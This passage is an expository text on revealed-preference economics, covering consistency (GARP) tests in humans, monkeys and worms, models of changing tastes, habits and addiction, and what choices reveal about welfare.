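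The researchers had first tried the experiment on economics graduate students and faculty. Most of them chose as much as they could of one good, and later explained that they knew this would guarantee that they passed the consistency test. They cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Their choices were consistent, but would have badly misled anyone who took them as evidence of a taste for crisps or juice.

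How many people choose consistently depends on the task. Harbaugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 142 students divided money between themselves and someone else under eight different budgets, and only 9 per cent had any violations. In another, 42 students chose among eight goods under ten budgets, and 24 of them violated GARP.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest of these experiments. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue and a red account, and the computer drew a new budget line each time. Dan Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, later presented the scores of 1,182 Dutch adults. The median Afriat index was 0.93, and he noted that many people had virtually no violations. But a tenth scored below about 0.68, close to our drinker's score when she contradicted herself.

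People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had, on average, 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. Consistent choosers may manage their money better, but whatever helps someone concentrate through 25 similar decisions may also help them get rich in other ways. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much of their wealth comes from consistency.

### Monkeys with tokens

Researchers have to teach animals prices by letting them trade. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, gave capuchin monkeys metal discs to exchange for food, one at a time. Three monkeys each had 12 discs to spend on pieces of apple and either grapes or cubes of gelatin. Once a monkey's choices were stable, the researchers halved the price of apple and cut the monkey's budget to nine or ten discs, so that it could still buy roughly what it had bought before.

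To satisfy GARP, a monkey had to buy at least as much apple as it had bought at the old price. On average, all three did. One monkey's purchases rose from 5.6 pieces a session to 13.8, another's from 5.0 to 12.8, and AG's from 6.1 to 9.0.

AG's result is weak evidence of a response to price, because a monkey choosing at random would have done almost exactly the same. Such a monkey would spend about six of its 12 discs on apple and get six pieces. With nine discs and apple at half price, it would spend about 4.5 discs on apple and get nine pieces. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that always went to the same side, without looking at the food, would also have done the same. The other two monkeys did shift their spending towards apple. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes a later experiment in which seven capuchins with no clear preference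 between two brands learned that one had become cheaper. They then chose the cheaper brand between 70 and 98 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested the monkeys' average purchases, whereas researchers usually test each choice a person makes. When Allen and colleagues compared individual sessions in the capuchin data, they found that two of the three monkeys, including AG, had made inconsistent choices. All three still fitted a random utility model. So whether these monkeys count as rational depends on whether the test allows their preferences to vary.

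Most experiments with rats and pigeons used a similarly mild test, with lever presses in place of tokens. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons took less of a food when it required more presses and the researchers allowed them extra presses to compensate.

Macaques have passed more demanding tests. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017), two rhesus monkeys chose between pairs of drinks on a touchscreen. Each option contained set amounts of two liquids, such as blackcurrant and grape juice. The researchers adjusted one amount until the monkey chose each option half the time, which they took to mean that it valued the two equally. They found 921 of these indifference points over several months. One monkey, for example, would give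 up about two units of blackcurrant juice to gain one unit of grape juice.

The macaques' choices varied, but their choice frequencies formed a consistent ranking. If a monkey usually chose A over B and B over C, it usually chose A over C. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of options. This is good evidence that those two monkeys had a stable ranking, including for drinks they could hardly have encountered in the wild.

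### A worm that shops

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, eats bacteria, and some kinds help it grow faster than others. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues held each worm by its middle between two streams of liquid, one carrying high-quality bacteria and the other medium-quality. The worm could swing its head into either stream. Electrodes recorded each contraction of its throat, and the researchers treated these contractions as the worm's money. Diluting a food made it more expensive, because the worm got fewer bacteria per swallow.

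The researchers offered seven combinations of prices and budgets and found no violations of GARP. The worms ate less of a food when its price rose, and took most of their swallows from the worse food when the better one was dilute enough. But each worm faced only one of the seven combinations, and the researchers analysed averages across worms, so they did not test whether any individual worm chose consistently.

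Even so, consistent behaviour of this kind can't require much thought. The worm bends its head further towards the side that smells better, which is enough to make it spend longer there. Katzen and colleagues point out that neither consistent choice nor reasoning requires the other. The test uses only choices and prices, so researchers can apply it to households or AI systems as well as to people who deliberate about every purchase.

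The worms' preferences were also largely learned. In earlier experiments, newly hatched larvae gathered equally on the two foods, then came to favour the better one over about a day of feeding. In the new experiments, worms that had spent time with both foods preferred the better one more strongly than untrained worms did, but training had no detectable effect on mutants short of dopamine. Both trained and untrained worms satisfied GARP, so learning changed what the worms preferred without making their choices inconsistent.

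### How often would a random chooser pass?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that many patterns economists attribute to rational choice would appear even if people chose at random. If buyers pick a random point on their budget line, they will on average buy less of a good when its price rises, because they can no longer afford as much of it. The law of demand can therefore hold for a group of buyers even if none of them has a preference. AG's purchases are a small example.

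Someone who chooses at random may fail GARP. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how often this would happen on a given test. The proportion of random choosers who fail is the test's power, and we can't learn much from a test with low power.

The two weeks at the counter make a very weak test. Suppose a random chooser is equally likely to pick any point on each week's budget line, and can buy fractions of a coffee. In week one she can buy anywhere from zero to nine coffees, and she could afford the same bundle in week two only if it has at most three coffees, which has a probability of 1/3. She could have afforded her week-two bundle in week one only if it has at most three pastries, which also has a probability of 1/3. She contradicts herself only if both happen, so she fails with probability 1/9 and passes 89 per cent of the time. Our drinker's first pair of purchases, (5, 2) and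 (2, 5), passed GARP, but that is hardly evidence that she was trying to maximise anything.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a simple way to take this into account:

predictive success = pass rate − pass rate of random choosers

The 11-year-olds in Oregon score 0.60 (0.62 − 0.02), and the seven-year-olds score 0.24. If everyone passed the two-week test, the score would be only 0.11.

The test on the worms was also weak. Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass it 87 per cent of the time. They therefore used the worms' behaviour to predict what the worms would choose on the 11 budgets used with the Oregon children, where random choices would pass only 6 per cent of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98 per cent of the time. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the researchers didn't offer real worms all 11 budgets.

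Data from ordinary shopping often have the same weakness. When prices change only a little and incomes rise, a household can usually afford everything it bought the year before, and its budget lines may never cross, in which case it will pass the consistency test whatever it buys.

Passing a GARP test with high power rules out random choice, but someone following a simple rule can still pass. Someone who always spends half their money on each of two goods will pass every GARP test, because those choices maximise the amount of one good multiplied by the amount of the other. Someone who always spends everything on coffee will also pass, even if they order it purely out of habit.

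### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that people's choices can be orderly even when the values behind them are partly accidental. They showed 55 MIT students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might really have to buy it.

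The digits had nothing to do with what the products were worth, but students with higher digits offered more. Those in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they paid people to listen to unpleasant noises. People who had first considered a high payment demanded more than those who had first considered a low one, but both groups asked for more money to listen for longer. Either group's answers would have seemed sensible to someone who hadn't seen the other's.

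A GARP test could miss an influence like this. If a random number doubled what someone would pay for everything on a menu, they would still rank the items the same way and make the same choices among them. An observer could detect the number's influence only by comparing people who had seen different numbers, or by watching one person decide how much money to keep.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is less dependable than it first appeared. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with everyday goods and none with simple gambles. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect than the original. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked a large group of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price,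 and the random price had no clear effect on how much they later demanded for it.

These results make it doubtful that a random number would usually triple what people will pay for a keyboard. People may be more easily influenced when they have little idea what something is worth, such as how much they should be paid to listen to a horrible noise. But the argument about consistency doesn't depend on a large effect, because consistent answers can't rule out an anchor's influence even if anchors rarely work.

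### Consistency and origins

Passing a demanding test is evidence that a chooser's ranking stayed fairly stable during the test, but not that the ranking existed beforehand. The drinker and her coffee-loving sister would get identical scores because they make the same choices, though for different reasons.

Testing our drinker at nineteen would not have made consistency a better guide. She would have passed by refusing coffee whenever she could have something else, just as she passes at thirty-five by choosing coffee whenever she can. An economist would find a contradiction only by combining the two sets of choices, and it would suggest that something had changed in the meantime without identifying what. Biologists watched larvae that had never eaten, and so discovered, without using GARP, that the worms' preferences are largely learned.

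## How do economists model tastes that change?

Our drinker may choose differently at thirty-five than she did at nineteen because her preferences changed. Or she may have always wanted the same things, such as pleasure and alertness, and now gets more of them from a cup of coffee. Economists have used both explanations for decades, and the same purchases often fit either.

### Getting better at listening

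*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), by the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, makes the best-known case for unchanging tastes. Its title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that argument is pointless once two people like different things. Stigler and Becker instead proposed that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in tastes has given up on explaining it. They preferred to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including implicit prices that aren't posted in any shop.

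They found these hidden prices by treating a household as a small factory. People buy goods in order to make what they really want, and they use their own time and skill to do it. For example, the more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. Stigler and Becker explain this with a utility function that never changes:

utility = U(music appreciation, everything else)

A listener produces music appreciation from time and skill:

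music appreciation = M(listening time, music capital)

Music capital is a kind of consumption capital, the stock of past experience that changes how much a person gets out of a good. It builds up as the person listens:

music capital now = h(past music appreciation, education)

The more capital a listener has, the more appreciation each hour produces. The cost of one more unit of appreciation is

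cost = value of an hour ÷ appreciation gained from an extra hour − value of time saved later

The last term is there because listening today also makes future listening more productive. Suppose a beginner's time is worth £12 an hour, and an hour of listening produces two units of appreciation. Each unit takes £6 worth of time, but if it also saves £1 worth of time later, its net cost is £5. Once the listener has enough experience to get four units from an hour, each takes only £3 worth of time. The saving shrinks with age because fewer years remain in which to benefit, but Stigler and Becker expect the gain in skill to outweigh this, at least while the listener is young. So the listener consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper.

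Ignoring future savings, listening time grows only if demand is elastic, which means that people spend more in total on something when its price falls. Suppose the beginner wanted two units at £6 each, which took an hour. If the price is now £3 and the listener wants three units, 45 minutes is enough. Six units would take an hour and a half.

Our drinker may likewise have learned to notice flavours that she missed in her first cup. Stigler and Becker's approach could even accommodate inborn differences. A person who finds PROP extremely bitter might want the same pleasures as a non-taster but get less pleasure from broccoli. This flexibility makes it very hard to refute the claim that everyone's tastes are alike. Stigler and Becker accept that they can't prove the claim directly and ask economists to judge it by how useful its explanations are.

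### When the capital runs down

Some experiences reduce consumption capital. Stigler and Becker's example is euphoria, which a user produces with heroin. The more euphoria the user has had, the less each dose produces.

Suppose a dose of heroin gives ten units of euphoria at first and five units later. Each unit now costs twice as much, so the user settles for less euphoria. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight needs 1.6 doses instead of one, so heroin use grows even though euphoria falls. One who cuts back to four units needs only 0.8 of a dose. Heroin use grows only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that people spend more on it when it gets more expensive. Stigler and Becker therefore argue that people become addicted because they are insensitive to price, whereas the usual account is that addiction makes them insensitive.

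Researchers can test this. When people use more and more of a good, a tax should reduce their use only a little if the addiction is harmful, but a lot if it is beneficial, like the love of music. "Harmful" here means only that past use makes later use less productive. Coffee could be both, if a drinker learns to appreciate the flavour while growing tolerant of the caffeine.

### Habits that feed on themselves

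In models of habit formation, a person's preferences depend directly on what she consumed in the past. Robert Pollak published a version in 1970 in which consumers are myopic, as Crawford notes in *Habits Revealed* (2009). Yesterday's coffee affects how much a myopic consumer wants coffee today, but she doesn't consider how today's coffee will affect what she wants tomorrow.

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) assume that she does think about it. At each moment she gets

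utility = u(coffee now, other goods now, stock of past coffee)

The stock grows with each cup and wears off at a steady rate. She is potentially addicted if drinking more now leads her to drink more later. That happens only if a bigger stock raises the benefit of another cup by more than it raises the cup's full cost, including any future harm. People who care little about the future are more likely to become addicted to harmful goods, but even someone who foresees all the consequences may become addicted.

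A strong addiction can have a tipping point. Suppose half of a coffee drinker's stock of past consumption wears off each month, and each month she drinks two units less than her stock, or none if her stock is below two. With a stock of four, she drinks two units and loses two, so her stock stays at four. If a stressful month raises her stock to five, she drinks three units and loses only 2.5. Her stock rises to 5.5, so she drinks more the following month, and both keep rising. If an illness lowers her stock to three, she drinks one unit and loses 1.5, and within two months she has stopped drinking coffee.

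In a more realistic version, consumption would eventually level off at some high amount. Becker and Murphy use this pattern to explain why a divorce or job loss can start a lasting addiction, and why few people smoke just a little. They also predict that addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones, and that people quit strong addictions abruptly. The philosopher Jon Elster objects that many addicts are ambivalent and try to restrict their own future choices, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent plan.

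Becker and Murphy describe the preferences in their theory of habit as stable because the function u never changes, only the stock inside it. Stigler and Becker's music model takes the same form if we put the formula for music appreciation into the utility function, so that utility depends on listening time, music capital and everything else. Matyskova, Rogers and colleagues (2019) mention that habits can similarly be represented by a fixed utility function over whole sequences of actions.

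Whether our drinker's preferences changed therefore depends partly on what we ask her to rank. She now ranks coffee and hot chocolate differently than she did at nineteen. But she may always have ranked "coffee after years of drinking it" above hot chocolate and "coffee for the first time" below it.

### Preferences formed by markets

Other economists think that preferences themselves change, and that the economy helps to change them. They call such preferences endogenous because they form inside the system being studied. Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other economic institutions help to shape preferences. In *The Instability of Preferences*, Bronk and Beckert (2022) report his view that preferences are reasons for acting that people have made their own, often through reasoning and experience. They also quote Kenneth Boulding, who in 1969 mocked economists for believing in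 the "Immaculate Conception of the Indifference Curve", the idea that tastes simply exist and nobody can ask where they came from.

The two sides disagree about advertising, for example. Stigler and Becker imagine a jeweller whose customers want prestige. Advertising convinces them, rightly or wrongly, that the jewellery will bring them more of it. Prestige then seems cheaper, so they buy more jewellery, but their desire for prestige hasn't changed. Bronk and Beckert argue that marketing, shared stories and social norms also affect what people care about. People hold conflicting values that can't be measured on a common scale, so a campaign or a news event can change how they trade one against another.

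Suppose our drinker switches to fair-trade coffee after her colleagues do. Bronk and Beckert could say she has come to care about coffee growers. Stigler and Becker could say she has always wanted approval and fair-trade coffee now provides it. If she also buys it when nobody is looking, they could say she wants a clear conscience. But if economists can add a new ultimate want whenever the old ones fail to explain a choice, they can't use the claim that tastes never change to predict what she will buy next.

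### Two explanations for two weeks

Both approaches can easily fit the two purchases at the counter that failed GARP. In week one, when a coffee cost £1 and a pastry £2, a shopper spent £9 on one coffee and four pastries. In week two, with the prices swapped, she spent £9 on four coffees and one pastry.

Suppose first that her preferences changed, and that each week she maximises

coffeesᵃ × pastries¹⁻ᵃ

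With this function, she spends a fraction *a* of her money on coffee. Her purchases fit the function exactly if *a* was 1/9 in week one and 8/9 in week two.

Now suppose that she has always wanted as many units of alertness as pastries:

utility = the smaller of (units of alertness) and (pastries)

If a cup of coffee gave her four units of alertness in week one, her best choice was one coffee and four pastries. If she had become so tolerant by week two that a cup gave only a quarter of a unit, her best choice was four coffees and one pastry. Her tastes stayed the same, but each cup had less effect on her alertness.

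The purchases also fit the opposite story. Suppose her unchanging utility function is

utility = (enjoyment from coffee)^¾ + (pastries)^¾

She would then make the same two choices if each cup gave her a quarter of a unit of enjoyment in week one and four units in week two. So her purchases are consistent with coffee having become sixteen times less effective or sixteen times more enjoyable. Neither is plausible over a week, but the purchases alone don't rule out either.

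Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, prove that a change in taste is equivalent to a change in price. They add a term to an unchanging utility function:

utility = v(all goods) + α × coffee

Here α (alpha) can differ from one period to the next. A buyer with this function behaves exactly like someone whose tastes haven't changed but who faces a "virtual price":

virtual price = actual price − α ÷ extra utility from another pound

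If we take the shopper's tastes in week one as the baseline, the contradiction disappears when the virtual price of coffee in week two is below £1. At 90p, for example, her four coffees and one pastry would cost £4.60 and the other bundle £4.90, so she would no longer be rejecting a cheaper bundle that she liked better. Since coffee actually cost £2, the change in her taste must have been worth more than £1 a cup. Stigler and Becker could describe the same £1 as a fall in the hidden cost of enjoying coffee.

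### What further data could show

Adams and colleagues prove that if the amount someone buys of one good is different in every period, changes in taste for that good alone can explain any list of purchases. More purchases of the same kind therefore can't disprove a model that lets tastes change freely, so researchers have to restrict when or why tastes change before they can test anything.

Consumption capital and habits both depend on past experience. Researchers could give randomly chosen people free coffee for a few months, then see whether they buy more coffee than others at the same prices. If they do, passing moods and fashions are not the whole explanation. Researchers could then announce a future price rise to help distinguish myopic drinkers from those who plan ahead, because planners would have a reason to cut down now.

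Researchers could sometimes distinguish capital from taste by measuring what a cup of coffee does for the drinker. If coffee improves her reaction time no more than it used to, but she will pay more for that improvement, it is more natural to say that she values alertness more. The distinction is harder to draw for pleasure, because "she has become better at enjoying coffee" and "she has come to like coffee" may describe the same change. People who come to enjoy the burn of chilli fit either description.

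People may buy less of something now because they have had it before, or because they look forward to having it later. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, prove that no finite set of data on prices, interest rates and purchases is enough to distinguish habit from anticipation without further assumptions about people's preferences.

Some economists treat the choice between stable and changing tastes as one of convenience. A fixed utility function is easier to work with, and it encourages them to explain behavior by prices, incomes and past experience. Stigler and Becker defend stable tastes mainly on these grounds. This seems reasonable for predicting sales, but it is less satisfactory for deciding whether a change made a person better off, since the answer may depend on whether we use her old preferences or her new ones.

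### Brands that people take with them

Migration can help separate the effects of past experience and present prices, because people who move have the same shops as their new neighbours but a different history. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2010) studied 38,098 American households that scanned their purchases between 2006 and 2008. A survey recorded where one adult in each household was born, where they lived and when they had moved. For the two best-selling brands in each of 238 categories, such as canned soup, the researchers calculated how often each household chose the top one.

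They compared migrants with people who had never left either state:

relative share = (migrant's share − birth state's share) ÷ (new state's share − birth state's share)

The result is 0 if migrants shop like people in the state they left, and 1 if they shop like their new neighbours. Soon after a move, the average was about 0.6. Suppose lifelong residents choose the top brand 40 per cent of the time in one state and 60 per cent in another. A person who moves from the first state to the second would go almost at once from 40 to about 52 per cent. The remaining gap takes about 25 years to halve, which would bring the migrant to 56 per cent. Fifty years after moving, migrants still differed detectably from their neighbours.

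Economists would expect the immediate jump if prices, displays and availability affect what people buy. The slow change afterwards suggests that past experience matters too. That includes experience after childhood, because people who moved after the age of 25 also gradually came to shop like their neighbours.

Two checks suggest that migrants were not unusual before they moved. A small group moved during the study, and their purchases before the move were close to those of other people in their birth state. The researchers also examined 52 pairs of brands introduced in 1955 or later. People who had moved before both brands were on sale bought them in much the same proportions as their new neighbours, as expected if only experience with the brands mattered.

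Bronnenberg and colleagues fitted a myopic habit model to these results. Purchases in the model depend 62 per cent on current conditions and 38 per cent on a stock of past purchases, which they call brand capital. A year's purchases take about 26 years to lose half their influence. Since each year counts for so little, a temporary price cut has little lasting effect on a brand's market share. If one of two equal brands cut its price enough to raise its share from 50 to 56.2 per cent for a year, its share would fall back to 50.1 per cent when the price returned to normal.

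The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate habit from other effects of experience, such as advertising, learning about quality or watching what other people buy. Past experience mattered more for heavily advertised products and for products people consume together, such as beer and crisps, so its effect may involve more than habit.

A brand preference may have little to do with how the product tastes. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) reports that people regularly fail to tell leading brands apart in blind tests, even when they say they strongly prefer one. Someone could still prefer the same brand of cola long after moving across the country, yet be unable to identify it without the label.

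### The price of food from home

Habits like these can be expensive for people who have little to eat. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, used surveys of 240,040 Indian households from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded which of 169 foods they ate. About 6 per cent of the households had a husband or wife who had moved from another state. The surveys covered small groups of near neighbours, so Atkin could compare migrants with locals who faced almost the same prices.

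For the same spending on food, migrants got 1.6 per cent fewer calories than similar locals. The average gap is small partly because some migrants came from states whose usual foods were cheap where they now lived. The gap was widest, at 7.2 per cent, when both husband and wife were migrants and their home state's typical diet gave fewer calories for the money than the local one. At the surveys' average intake of 2,224 calories per person a day, a 7.2 per cent gap would be about 160 calories. Among such households that were undernourished, the gap was still 5.3 per cent.

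Migrants kept buying the foods of their home states. Atkin's evidence counts against the explanation that they didn't know about cheaper local foods or couldn't cook them well. That explanation would suit Stigler and Becker, because cooking skill would be a form of consumption capital. But it implies that migrants should catch up after some years, or as soon as one person in the household knows the local food, and Atkin found no sign of either. It also implies that the gap should have been larger when only the wife was a migrant than when only the husband was, because women usually bought and cooked the food, but the gap was larger when only the husband was.

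These findings make it likely that migrants simply preferred food from home, and that husbands had more say over what the family ate. They don't rule out a broader kind of consumption capital, in which people who grew up eating rice have learned to get more pleasure from it. Either way, families who were short of calories ate less in order to have the foods they liked.

### Testing for habits

Revealed-preference tests can allow for habits without assuming a particular utility function. In Crawford's test, a household's utility each quarter depends on its tobacco consumption in that quarter and the one before, and on everything else it buys. A household that plans ahead will smoke until

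price of tobacco = value of smoking it now + value of its effect next quarter

If smoking now will make the household worse off next quarter, the last term is negative. Nobody can observe the two values separately, so a computer searches for a way to split the prices between them, and a reasonable weight on the future, that together would make the purchases consistent. If it finds none, the household fails the test.

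Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each observed for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. He also tested the households against GARP and a life-cycle model, in which people plan their spending over time but past smoking has no effect on them. For comparison, he calculated how often random choosers would fail each test. The last column gives predictive success, the measure used earlier for the children in Oregon.

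| Test | Households that pass | Random choosers that pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% | 0.011 |
| Life-cycle model | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.015 |
| Habit model | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.002 |

About five times as many households pass when habits are added to the life-cycle model. But adding habits helps random choosers even more, so these results are no evidence that the habit model describes smokers well. Passing GARP is little better as evidence, since almost anyone would pass it on these data.

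About half of the households that failed came close, though. Crawford could make their purchases fit the habit model by changing the interest rate they faced by no more than about half a percentage point. Families do pay different rates, so this adjustment is reasonable, but it would also allow more random choosers to pass. Crawford adds that a household could pass for the wrong reason, because adding up purchases over a quarter makes them look smoother than they were, and smoothness can look like habit.

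### The smallest change that fits

Because a change in taste for one good can nearly always explain the data, Adams and colleagues look for the smallest changes that would do so. They use a computer program to find the values of α that satisfy a version of Afriat's inequalities and have the smallest sum of squares.

They applied this method to smoking in Britain between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. They used spending surveys from every second year and followed people who were aged 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and by how much they smoked. The surveys covered different households each year, so the researchers had to assume that the heavier smokers in each education group remained the heavier smokers.

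Higher prices alone could not explain the changes in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes moved away from tobacco significantly more in the better-educated group. Among heavy smokers, education made no significant difference, and in some years the smoking of the less educated ones could be explained with little change in taste. The tastes of heavy smokers who also drank heavily changed very little, whatever their education.

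Health information may explain part of this pattern. By 1996, 83 per cent of better-educated people and 72 per cent of less educated people knew that smoking causes heart disease, a wider gap than in 1984. Adams and colleagues compare anti-smoking campaigns to a tax, because putting people off tobacco has the same effect on their purchases as raising its price. If people's tastes change enough, the virtual value of their old habit can become negative, meaning someone would have to pay them to smoke as much as they once did.

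The method estimates the smallest change in tastes that fits the data, so the real changes could have been larger. It also treats everything that prices and spending don't explain as a change in taste. The researchers used data from every second year to reduce the influence of habit, assuming that habits weaken over two years. If smoking habits last as long as brand habits seem to, some of the measured change in taste could be the effect of past smoking.

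## What can choices show about a person's values?

Choices are good evidence of what a person will do in a similar situation. They also narrow down how much she wants one thing compared with another, and they sometimes show that one outcome would suit her better than another. To infer what she cares about, an observer also has to make assumptions about what she believes, what she noticed and what mistakes she makes, and more data about her choices can't replace those assumptions.

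### What the purchases support

In her two consistent weeks, our drinker bought five coffees and two pastries when a coffee cost £1 and a pastry £2, and two coffees and five pastries when the prices were swapped. Without taking a view on her motives, an economist could reasonably predict that she would buy much the same at those prices again.

The purchases also put bounds on her trade-offs. In week one she could have given up two coffees for a third pastry but didn't, so a third pastry was worth no more than two coffees to her. She also could have given up her second pastry for two more coffees but didn't, so that pastry was worth at least two more coffees to her.

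Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, work out what such data imply about bundles the buyer has never chosen. They assume that she prefers more to less, and that a blend of two bundles gives her at least the weighted average of their utilities. Suppose the counter offers her either (3, 4) or (4, 1). She could have afforded (4, 1) in both weeks, for £6 and then £9, so she likes both bundles she bought at least as much as (4, 1), and she likes (5, 2) strictly more. The bundle (3, 4) is a blend of one-third of (5, 2) and two-thirds of (2, 5). Every utility function that fits her purchases and meets the assumptions therefore ranks (3, 4) above (4, 1), so an economist can recommend (3, 4) without knowing which function is hers.

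Chambers and Echenique prove that this reasoning yields every comparison on which all such functions agree. It leaves the other comparisons open, and most are open when there are only a few purchases to reason from.

The same approach works for groups. If two customers' purchases show that each would prefer the other's order, the current arrangement is inefficient under any utility functions that fit those purchases. Economists can also put bounds on the waste by estimating how much the total amount of food could shrink while leaving everyone as well off as they are now.

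So far, "better for her" has meant "higher on a utility function that fits her purchases", but the two can differ in several ways.

### Beliefs and attention

A choice depends on what the chooser thinks she is getting. If the staff have mislabelled the coffee urns, a customer may buy decaffeinated coffee all week without preferring it.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin suggest measuring beliefs separately, by having people bet. Suppose a woman is about to see a coin tossed. She names a cutoff *q* between 0 and 1, and a computer then draws a number *r* at random. If *r* is below *q*, she bets on tails and wins $1 with probability 1 − *r* if tails comes up. Otherwise she bets on heads and wins $1 with probability *r* if heads comes up. If she thinks the chance of tails is P, tails is the better bet for her when

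P × (1 − r) > (1 − P) × r

which simplifies to P > r. She therefore does best by naming P as her cutoff. The method assumes little more than that she would like a better chance of winning a dollar, however the coin lands.

Suppose she names 0.5 before seeing any tosses, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Suppose also that after six heads she chooses to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the other way round. An observer who assumed that she understood coins would think both deals gave her an equal chance of each fruit, and would learn nothing from her choice about which she prefers. Once we know that she thinks tails is more likely, we can infer that she prefers blueberries.

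Professionals make this mistake too. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that loan officers were more likely to reject an application if they had just approved one, and estimated that in some conditions up to 9 per cent of decisions were such errors. They found a similar bias among American asylum judges. If a judge turns someone away because the last applicant succeeded, the decision doesn't show a harsher attitude to refugees.

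Choices also depend on which options the chooser notices. Suppose our drinker would like mint tea more than coffee, but the counter lists it on a board behind the coffee machine. If she has never read the board, she will buy coffee every day. Her purchases will satisfy GARP, because she consistently chooses the best of the drinks she knows about. An observer who counts everything on sale as an option will wrongly conclude that she prefers coffee to mint tea. If she notices the board only on some mornings, she will switch between the two drinks and seem indecisive, though her ranking of them never changes.

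### Mistakes

People can know all the options and still misjudge how they will feel about them. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe an experiment in which people with long-standing heroin addictions said how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, although both groups were choosing for the same future occasion. If even experienced users underestimate a craving they aren't feeling, a sixteen-year-old trying a first cigarette probably does too. Her choice is then poor evidence that, as Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction would imply, she has weighed up a lifetime of smoking and accepted it.

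One way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to show it to the person who made it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. This suggests that the original choices were mistakes rather than signs of unusual tastes, though some participants may have just wanted to look consistent.

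### Duty and manners

The economist Amartya Sen objected that people often choose something for reasons other than wanting it. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, only one of which is the chooser's own welfare.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely lets the second choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first says, and the second replies that in that case the first has nothing to complain about. An observer who relied on choices would have to agree, even though the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness and would rather have eaten the large one.

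Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if other people's suffering upsets you and you help them partly for that reason, and helping makes you feel better. You act from commitment if you help because you think it is right, even though you expect to be worse off. Economists can avoid the distinction by defining a person's interests as whatever she chooses. In *Rational fools*, Sen called this "definitional egoism" and pointed out that it requires only that a person's choices be consistent.

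Commitment makes a person's choices less reliable evidence of her welfare than of her values. If she keeps a burdensome promise to help someone move house, she shows that she cares about keeping promises. But an observer has to know about the promise to infer this, and otherwise he might conclude that she enjoys helping people move.

In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin show that motives of this kind can make it impossible to tell from choices which situations a person is better off in. Suppose our drinker buys a pastry and shares it whenever a certain colleague is there. She might enjoy sharing, or she might share because she would feel guilty if she didn't. Her happiness in the two cases could be:

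| | Colleague absent | Colleague present, she shares | Colleague present, she doesn't share |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys sharing | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| She would feel guilty | 5 | 3 | 1 |

She shares in both cases, but if guilt is her motive, she would be happier if the colleague stayed away. Giving her the chance to avoid the colleague may not help us identify her motive. If slipping away early would also make her feel guilty and lower her happiness to 2, she will stay and share.

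Kőszegi and Rabin prove that any pattern of choices is compatible with any claim about which situations make people happiest. In their most extreme example, a person who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if somebody imposed death on her without a choice. Her choices don't rule this out, so we have to rely on common sense to reject it.

### The planner and the anti-planner

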